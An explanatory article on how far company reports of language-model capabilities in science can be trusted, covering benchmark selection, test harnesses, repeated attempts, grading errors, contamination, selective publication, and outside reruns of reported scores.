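# How Reliable Are Public Reports of What Language Models Can Do in Science?

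## What companies claim about AI in science, and what makes a report reliable

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Recent models can also run code, search the web and work for hours as agents, choosing their own steps towards a goal. Scientists use them to analyse data, write software and attempt proofs. Most of what the public hears about how well the models do this work comes first from the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

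A capability claim is a public statement that a model can do something. Many such claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Developers publish the scores in technical reports, which describe new models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 of these reports, all for models that anyone can download, and notes that developers use them to describe the system, give its results, explain the training and name what they consider new. A system card reports a model's safety tests, often alongside capability results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects ranging from cyberattack tests to protein design.

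### Three kinds of claim

The most familiar kind of claim is a score on a set of science questions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 averaged 94.1% over five runs on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that specialists answer correctly and most other people do not. Anthropic now considers the test saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them, and plans to stop reporting it.

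An announcement of a discovery, such as a new theorem or an unknown gene system, contains several claims, some of which may be true and others false. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents at its biology lab had found a strange DNA pattern in viral genomes, as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported. An announcement like this makes four claims: that the pattern exists, that nobody had described it before, that it matters, and that the agents found it without much help from people. Within days, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that a scientist doubted the AI had made the breakthrough independently, which is a separate question from whether the pattern exists.

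Companies also claim that models affect scientists' work, for example that researchers who use a model save five hours a week. Checking such a claim requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken them without the model, which can't be obtained by testing the model alone. Asking the scientists is faster and cheaper than running a trial that gives the model to some of them at random, but the trial may well produce a different number.

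Evidence for one kind of claim does little to support another. For example, a model can score highly on an exam without having discovered anything, or make a genuine discovery without speeding up work in the average laboratory.

### How a claim travels

A claim usually begins as an internal result. Company staff test a model or use it on a research problem, and at first only they can check what happened, because they hold the prompts, the logs and often the only copy of the model. A test that the developer runs or reports is called a first-party evaluation, and one that someone else runs is called a third-party evaluation. Anthropic states in its September card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house, also engages external testers, and generally takes the figures for rival models from those rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. The categories overlap when a company publishes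 an outsider's result in its own document. In the June card, for example, Anthropic reports a physics score that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured independently. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers frequently mention outside testers in system cards only in general terms and say little about their methods.

The result then appears in a company document, a launch post or a message from a member of staff. Independent evaluators, academic specialists and rival companies can now check it if they have access to the model and the materials, but sometimes they don't. In its June launch post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained another model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was a hundredth of its size. The company intended to publish the results in the coming months, so readers in June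 could not test the claim. Benchmark scores can also be impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, and it notes that outsiders cannot reproduce one of the model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, because some questions take the model longer than the public interface allows.

One way to check a reported result is to reproduce it, by rerunning the same test on the same model and comparing the results. To do this, the checker needs to know the prompt, the tools, the surrounding software, the number of attempts and the computing budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks, the benchmark's maintainers got 81% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic got 83% with the same model in the same configuration. Nobody had deliberately changed anything, which suggests that a lead of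 one or two points means little.

Replication is testing the same claim again with new data, new tasks or a new study. The MathArena project makes this possible in mathematics by drawing research-level problems every month from the abstracts of new papers. Replication can reveal problems that reproduction misses. If a model saw the questions and answers during training, rerunning the test will produce the same inflated score, so detecting the inflation requires new questions.

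Neither kind of check is common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. That party is not always the developer, since the collection also draws on public leaderboards. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, while the outsiders supplied only 16.6% of them on average.

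Next, journalists turn the document into a story. They can ask scientists with no stake in the result, and any reader can compare the story with the original, although it may be a 300-page PDF. The wording tends to change at this step. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a trade-press story, attributes the benchmark results to the company in its body, but its full headline includes "major gains in coding and science" without attribution. Survey researchers can measure what people end up believing and compare it with the record. By the time a claim reaches the public, it may well no longer include the number of attempts, the test setup or the name of the tester.

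### Four questions about reliability

It is tempting to ask simply whether a report is true. That is too coarse, because a report can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with falsehood. Reliability is better treated as four separate questions:

- Is the statement true as worded?
- Does the reader get the context needed to understand it?
- Does the evidence support the wider conclusion that people draw from it?
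- If there is an error, does someone correct it where readers will see the correction?

A report can state a score correctly but omit important context and draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a company announces that its model scored 90% on a chemistry exam on which doctoral chemists average 70%. Both figures are correct, but the company does not mention that the model answered every question 32 times and a program kept the most common answer. With one attempt per question, which is all the chemists had, the model scores 72%. A newspaper then reports that AI has overtaken chemists. That conclusion would be unjustified even if the company had disclosed the 32 attempts, because the exam is multiple choice, with four options per question, whereas working chemists plan syntheses, run them and find out why they went wrong.

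In July 2024, Chan argued in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that companies' specific statements about benchmark performance are almost always correct, but their headline claims often mislead. The models Chan discussed are long out of date, but the distinction still holds up well. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, the version on general release. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 scored lower because its safety filters passed the work to an older model in 20.9% of trials. Anthropic printed both figures, but a journalist who quoted only the higher one would have reported an accurate score for a product that most readers could not use.

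Shared standards are also weakest for context. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

Whether a score supports a wider conclusion depends largely on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, advises evaluators to define that ability precisely before testing, since the definition limits the claims they can later make. In the June scores, Mythos 5 got 94.1% on GPQA Diamond but 28.6% on CritPt, whose 70 physics challenges each imitate an entry-level research project. Faulty questions may explain some of that gap, since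 by September Anthropic was reporting scores on a corrected version. Even so, a GPQA Diamond score is evidence only that a model can answer graduate-level science questions, not that it can do graduate-level science.

Developers can also claim more than their evidence supports when they credit a gain to one new design feature. Across the 40 technical reports, Türkoğlu counted 73 claims of novelty in a model's architecture or training. For 19 of these, the developers compared the model with and without the feature while holding size and data constant, but for 34 they offered no comparison. Türkoğlu stresses that an untested claim may still be true. The totals are approximate because language models did the counting, with an automatic check that each quotation existed.

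Companies do correct their reports. On 8 April 2026, a day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic fixed several charts that carried the wrong model name. It listed these changes at the front of each document, which is good practice. But someone who had read the misattributed quotation in a news story would have had to return to page 2 of the PDF to learn of the error.

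### Errors in both directions

Companies that sell language models have a reason to overstate their results, because impressive ones help them win customers, investors and staff. Overstatement can also be unintentional. Chan points out that a model's performance is hard to measure, and that developers update models without announcing it, so rivals compare their own models with the wrong version.

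For dangerous abilities, the incentive can reverse. A company that reports that its model helps people build weapons invites regulation and delay, so it may gain from a reassuring result. Chan gives the example of an OpenAI test of whether GPT-4 helped experts and students plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the task into five stages. Access to GPT-4 improved the experts' performance at all five and the students' at three, and by Chan's account the combined effect was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five unrelated tests, applied the stricter threshold that statisticians use when many tests raise the odds of a chance finding, and reported no significant effect. That threshold is standard for separate hypotheses, but it is disputed whether five stages of a single task count as separate. Chan's approach is more suitable if the question is whether the model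 helps someone complete the whole task. The example does not prove that OpenAI chose its method in order to reassure.

Low scores can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. One is too little elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without enough of it, testers may miss abilities that the model has but does not display under default settings. Faulty marking can also hide a model's abilities. When Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, it found that the hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions. Anthropic has an interest in that finding, and outsiders would have to inspect the same transcripts to confirm it.

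Critics have incentives too, because a striking failure attracts readers much as a striking success does. A critic who tests an old model, or prompts a new one carelessly, can produce a real failure that is weak evidence about current systems. Models improve so quickly that even recent results can be out of date. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that researchers drew from scientific workflows, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5, its June model, and 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which it released less than three months later. The gap is several times the margin of error. Anyone who cited the June result that autumn as evidence of what AI can do would have badly understated it.

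Readers can doubt how companies report results and still accept that models have become very capable. By late 2026, models carry out long software and data analysis tasks with little supervision. Mythos 5 averaged 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, graded by other AI models. The contest took place after Anthropic had collected almost all of the training data. In the same year, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

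## How a company produces a benchmark score

A benchmark score depends on the model and on decisions by the people who test it. They pick a benchmark, a subset of its questions, a test setup, a number of attempts and a grader. They also choose which rival models and human results appear beside the score, and someone decides which results to publish. Each decision may be reasonable, but some change the score by a point or two and others by more than thirty points.

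### Which benchmark

The best model on one science test is often second on another. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks come from scientific workflows, but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the hard subset of the physics benchmark CritPt. OpenAI can therefore accurately claim to have the best model for scientific workflows, while Anthropic can claim the best one for physics.

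A harder problem is construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability the announcement names. A multiple-choice test of "scientific reasoning" also rewards a model for remembering facts and ruling out implausible options, and the score does not show how the model reached its answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmark papers tried to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a settled definition of it, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

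The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests for AI "fundamentally misleading". The criticism has some merit. A person who can translate an inscription in ancient Palmyrene has usually trained for years and picked up many related skills, which a model that can translate it may lack. But exam scores still carry some information about models, since those that do well on hard exams have also been the ones producing new mathematics.

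Benchmark scores also depend on how the questions are chosen. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected any question that leading models could already answer (University of Sydney, 2026). That filter partly caused the low scores in early 2025, so they are a poor estimate of how models would do on expert questions in general. By 1 May 2026, the best score in a table from the data company Scale AI, reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 46.4%.

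### Which questions, and how many

Many benchmarks have several parts, and a model can do much better on one part than another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, publishes 25 demonstration games and keeps others hidden. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 7.8% on the benchmark and 13.3% on the public games. The lower score presumably comes from the hidden games.

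An average can also hide opposite results in individual subjects. Chan recalls that Google's PaLM beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 69.6% to 65% on a broad exam of academic subjects, although that version was substantially better at coding and mathematics. Both models are long obsolete, but any benchmark that combines many subjects into one score can hide such differences.

Chance also affects the score, because GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are only a sample of the similar ones that could have been written. If a model answers 85% of them correctly, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. That is roughly how far the model's score on a new set of 198 such questions would typically be from its true success rate. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 80% to 90%. If two such models make their errors independently, the standard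 error of the difference between their scores is about 3.6 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

Testers can measure the gap between the models more precisely with the same data by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose both models are right or both are wrong on 178 of the 198 questions, and on the other 20 the first is right 12 times and the second 8 times. The first model leads by four questions, or 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is now about 2.3 points, so the lead could still easily be luck. Testers would need about 5,100 questions to bring the standard error of a single 85% score down to half a point.

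Averaging over five runs, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. The standard error covers only chance, so a score can have a tiny margin of error and still be wrong by ten points because the answer key has mistakes.

### The test setup

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a clear recent example of how much the setup can affect a score. A model plays the benchmark's games through a harness, the software that shows it each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

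OpenAI changed both by keeping the reasoning and using compaction, in which the model summarises a long history instead of losing the start of it. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize later began reporting two scores for OpenAI's models. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and its Provider Adapter harness adds preserved reasoning and compaction. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

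| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

It's not obvious which column is the right one. The standard setup treats every developer's model alike, which is useful for comparing them. The adapted setup is closer to what customers use, because OpenAI turns on both features in its own products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts general settings that are open to every customer and weren't built for this benchmark, as long as the settings and the cost are clear. He also concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

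The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol also had preserved reasoning and compaction in July and reached only 38.3%, so most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must come from something else, most obviously the newer model. The software around a model can still raise its score substantially. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

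The setup also includes how long the model may think, and the effect of this setting can depend on the harness. On the Standard harness, ARC Prize measured 38.6% for GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapted harness, the model scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at all four settings from medium to maximum. On the Standard harness, the medium run cost more than the maximum run, about $48,000 against $26,000, because the model needed more moves to finish the games. At these prices, few outsiders will repeat the test.

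### How many attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it fails eight times in a row with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, and succeeds at least once in eight attempts about 94% of the time. Researchers call the 30% rate pass@1 and the 94% rate pass@8. If a company reports its own model's pass@8 of 94% beside a rival's pass@1 of 30%, the two models might be equally good.

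That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. A model could also average 30% by always solving three tasks in ten and never solving the other seven, and eight attempts would then leave its score at 30%. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these two cases, so a model's pass@8 has to be measured and can't be calculated from its average score.

Whether pass@8 is fair to report depends on whether anyone can tell which of the eight attempts succeeded. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean often can, so one valid proof is enough, though eight attempts take eight times the compute. A doctor has no such checker for eight conflicting diagnoses, so they help little even if one is correct.

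A majority vote, by contrast, needs no outside check. A program collects the answers and submits the most common one, which strengthens the model's existing tendency. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 70% of the time, a vote over nine independent attempts is right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the vote is right about 10% of the time, even though there is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine attempts is right. On a question with many possible answers, a vote can still succeed when the model is right only 30% of the time, but only if no wrong answer is more common than the right one.

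Developers rarely report how often a model succeeds on every try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when the scoring required correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants.

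The stricter rule combines two ideas that psychologists have long used to judge tests of people. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies them to models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same question, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions that differ only in details that shouldn't matter. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second, for instance by giving the same answer every time until someone changes the names in the question.

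Some of the drop from 97% to 86% is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The higher score already reflected occasional failures, and the lower one expresses them in the form that matters to someone who wants to leave a model unattended.

The questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks either. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter lets in many questions that models usually get right. If all five models were right 95% of the time on a question, the chance of at least one error in the 20 tries would still be 64%. But the filter leaves out questions the models never miss, so the exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy tasks in general.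 About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters more for reading a plot than for checking a proof. It counts in the exam's favour that Google published a ranking that its own models do not lead. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest consistent score, 92.4%.

### The grader and the answer key

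The simplest grader is a program that compares the model's answer with the key. It is consistent, but it can reject "one half" because the key lists "0.5". *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) warns in its instructions to question reviewers that exact matching sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, and asks them to check for this. These errors affected the choice of questions as well as the marking, because a question that a model had answered correctly could look like one it had got wrong.

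Longer answers need a judge, which is now often another language model. Even small error rates in the judge can change the score. If a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly scores 76.4%. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents and improve them, uses models both as graders and as the simulated customer. It acknowledges that their judgments are noisy and that nobody has yet measured how noisy.

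Human graders can be unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects the evidence, starting with studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers marking identical exams differed by dozens of points. In a recent study of programming coursework, 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work twice. In one British medical examination, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in twenty-five pass-or-fail results. A company that uses a model instead of people to grade answers may not make its scores less reliable, but it should still test the model on answers of known quality.

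Even a perfect grader will give wrong marks if the answer key is wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The benchmark's own team then reviewed questions in those fields and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even the lower figure is high for an exam whose scores people quote to the nearest tenth of a point. The team said it hoped to revise the questions continuously, and later launched a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, according to Wikiwand.

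Part of the explanation is that *Humanity's Last Exam* did not require reviewers to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. The filter against easy questions also raised the share with wrong answer keys. If 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95, the organisers discard those 76 and keep 19. Models almost never match a wrong key, so all 5 bad questions survive, and their share rises from 5% to 21%.

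A question that every model misses may also be faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that the dataset does not include, and another has a typing error that leaves it without a well-formed correct option. When models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key is worth rechecking. However, twelve models can share a mistake, and no clinician has reviewed these 107 questions.

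If 18% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 82%. A model could score higher by making some of the same errors as the key, but a much higher score would suggest either that the key has fewer errors than its critics think or that the model has had access to the key.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on enormous collections of web text, and people post benchmark questions on web pages, in papers and in discussion forums. A developer can search the training text for exact copies and delete them, but this will miss translations, paraphrases and blog posts that work through the solution. The model may then score well by remembering, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

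The usual defence is to keep some questions secret. Humanity's Last Exam holds back a private set, so a model that does far better on the public questions than on the private ones will attract suspicion. But a tester still has to send the secret questions to the company's servers to get answers, unless anyone can download the model.

SWE-bench Verified had trouble with both contamination and grading. It consists of 500 real software problems from public projects, and OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having people screen out defective tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Although contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.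 A model that has memorised the official solution will pass even the tests that wrongly reject other correct solutions.

This makes small gains near the top of an old benchmark hard to interpret. A model that moves from 80% to 85% may have become better at programming, or it may have learned more of the quirks in the tests. OpenAI's decision was sensible, but the reasons for it also apply to the scores that companies, including OpenAI, had been announcing on the benchmark for a year and a half.

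### Rival models and human baselines

A score is more informative next to other models' scores, and the developer usually chooses those too. In 2024, Chan found that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. One of these, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. On another test, OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, next to rivals' scores obtained without that prompting. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but obscured the difference.

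Comparisons between scores on different subsets of a benchmark are easier to miss. The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 was based on scores of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record. Its 30.2% is about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the benchmark proper, but only 2.3 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public games, so the two models may well have been tested on different games.

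The fairest comparison has one tester run every model under the same setup, but most developers don't do this. In the 40 technical reports that Türkoğlu examined in November 2026, developers reran the rival models under one setup in 8 and copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a rival's model, but readers then need to know which scores they copied. Rerunning every comparison model is sometimes possible, as Mistral AI did for Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023.

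A fair comparison of finished models can show which one scores higher, but finding out why takes a controlled comparison, with and without the new feature. Developers supplied one for 19 of the 73 novelty claims that Türkoğlu counted, and for another 20 they supplied a comparison in which other things also changed. Only 4 of the 40 reports, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards, mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs. This is understandable because repeating a full training run is very expensive, but readers can't tell how much a score would change if the developer trained the same model again.

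These counts should be read with some caution. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the reports, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. No person has checked their coding against the passages. The two coders agreed fairly well on reruns, copied scores and outside tests, with values of 0.73 to 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample leaves out closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It also leaves out the least documented model designs of all, the 80 in the same software library whose documentation links to no paper.

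How a model's score compares with human performance also depends on the choice of human baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the environments, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because the benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. At launch, the standard for each level was the second-best result among people playing it for the first time, and the formula squared the ratio of that person's moves to the player's own. A player who needed twice as many moves as that person got 25%, and one who needed ten times as many got 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is far below 100% but only about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. The choice of baseline matters much less for GPT-6 Astra, which used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

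### Which results to publish

The last decision, which results to publish, is risky because the company makes it after seeing the scores. Suppose two equally good models are tested on five benchmarks of 198 questions each, and both have a true success rate of 85% on every benchmark. If their errors are independent, the first model's largest lead over the second will average about 4 points. A company that published only that result would be reporting a real score, but the lead would be due entirely to luck.

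Companies are largely free to make this kind of selection. Chan noted that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and suspected that GPT-4o did worse on the missing ones. In 2026, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out, gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. The model may have done badly on GDPval, or OpenAI may not have run the test or may no longer have thought it useful. Readers could know the reason only if OpenAI had said beforehand which tests it would report.

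## What outsiders find when they rerun the scores

Rerunning a test checks whether a developer reported a score correctly, but not whether it published only its best results. On the best-known science exam, outsiders' reruns have mostly given about the same scores as developers reported. On other tests, reruns have sometimes given very different scores, for reasons that range from a stray line break to a company testing one model and releasing another.

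### Eight scores on GPQA Diamond

Every GPQA Diamond question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* gives an example question that states the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access.

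Epoch AI compared published scores on this exam with results from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score (± standard error) | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% ± 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
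| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% ± 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% ± 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% ± 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% ± 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% ± 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% ± 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% ± 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the result of a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch's score. If only chance separated the two scores, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so Epoch counts a gap as significant only if z falls outside that range. For GPT-5, z is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. None of the eight gaps was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

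With a standard error of about 2.7 points, the test detects only gaps above 1.96 × 2.7, or 5.3 points. It would miss a 3-point inflation about four times in five. The results make a ten-point exaggeration by any of these developers very unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest one.

Taking the models together gives a tighter limit on inflation. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. Epoch's error bars imply a standard error of about 1 point for that average, so the gap could be noise. Average inflation of much more than 3 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

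Those error bars are probably too wide for judging the gap, though. They mostly reflect which 198 questions happened to be in the exam, and the developers used the same 198, so most of that chance variation cancels out when the scores are compared. The seven gaps also differ from one another by only about a point, and a test based on that spread would make the average lead significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. Seven models is a small sample, but developers may well have a small real advantage on this exam, perhaps because they know which settings suit their own models. Epoch notes that a developer could also raise its score by taking a majority vote over many answers, but found no evidence that any had.

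The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, and Epoch AI's records contain a counterexample. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, a gap of more than three standard errors. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or their temperature (how randomly the model picks its words). The table leaves out this model because Epoch used a later one from Anthropic.

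Repeating the exercise with current models would reveal less. Artificial Analysis measures 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, so its developer could overstate that score by at most 3.7 points.

### Why a larger audit found more disagreement

The June 2026 audit by Reuel and colleagues looks far more alarming. It found that nearly every model-benchmark pair had a score from only one organisation, but where several had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores diverged in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

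The audit counts a group of reported scores as divergent if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. This rule doesn't account for chance. On a contest with 30 questions, two questions are worth 6.7 points, so two careful testers whose runs differ by two answers would count as divergent. A group with more reporters is also more likely to cross the threshold, because each added score can widen the gap between highest and lowest but can't narrow it.

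The 51.9% also applies to a small part of the collection. Roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs had reports from more than one party, and only 7.2% of those pairs contained a divergent score. The denominators presumably differ because the parties had not reported the same metric for most of the 900 pairs.

Scores can also differ for reasons other than a developer inflating its results. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic subjects, the audit lists a score for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, neither of which built the model. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, range from 84.7% on LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

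Both studies can therefore be right. The largest of the eight gaps in Epoch's table is 2.8 points, so none would count as divergent under the audit's rule, while the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails both tests. Epoch repeated a simple exam under settings it controlled, whereas Reuel and colleagues took whatever people had published, including agent tests where the surrounding software matters a great deal. A published GPQA Diamond score is usually close to what a careful outsider will get, but two scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from quite different tests.

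Readers often can't find out how the tests differed. In the reports that the audit could pair, outsiders' entries lacked most of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and developers' entries lacked all of them. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, the audit checks for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. The gaps in developers' entries are partly due to how the database is filled in, because a setting that a company published in a PDF counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database.

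A third comparison suggests a larger advantage for developers than Epoch found. In *Close, But How Close?*, a project from the SPAR research fellowship, Donahue (2026) matched 194 pairs of developer and independent scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Developers' scores would be expected to be higher if developers tune the setup to their own model while outsiders use one setup for all models.

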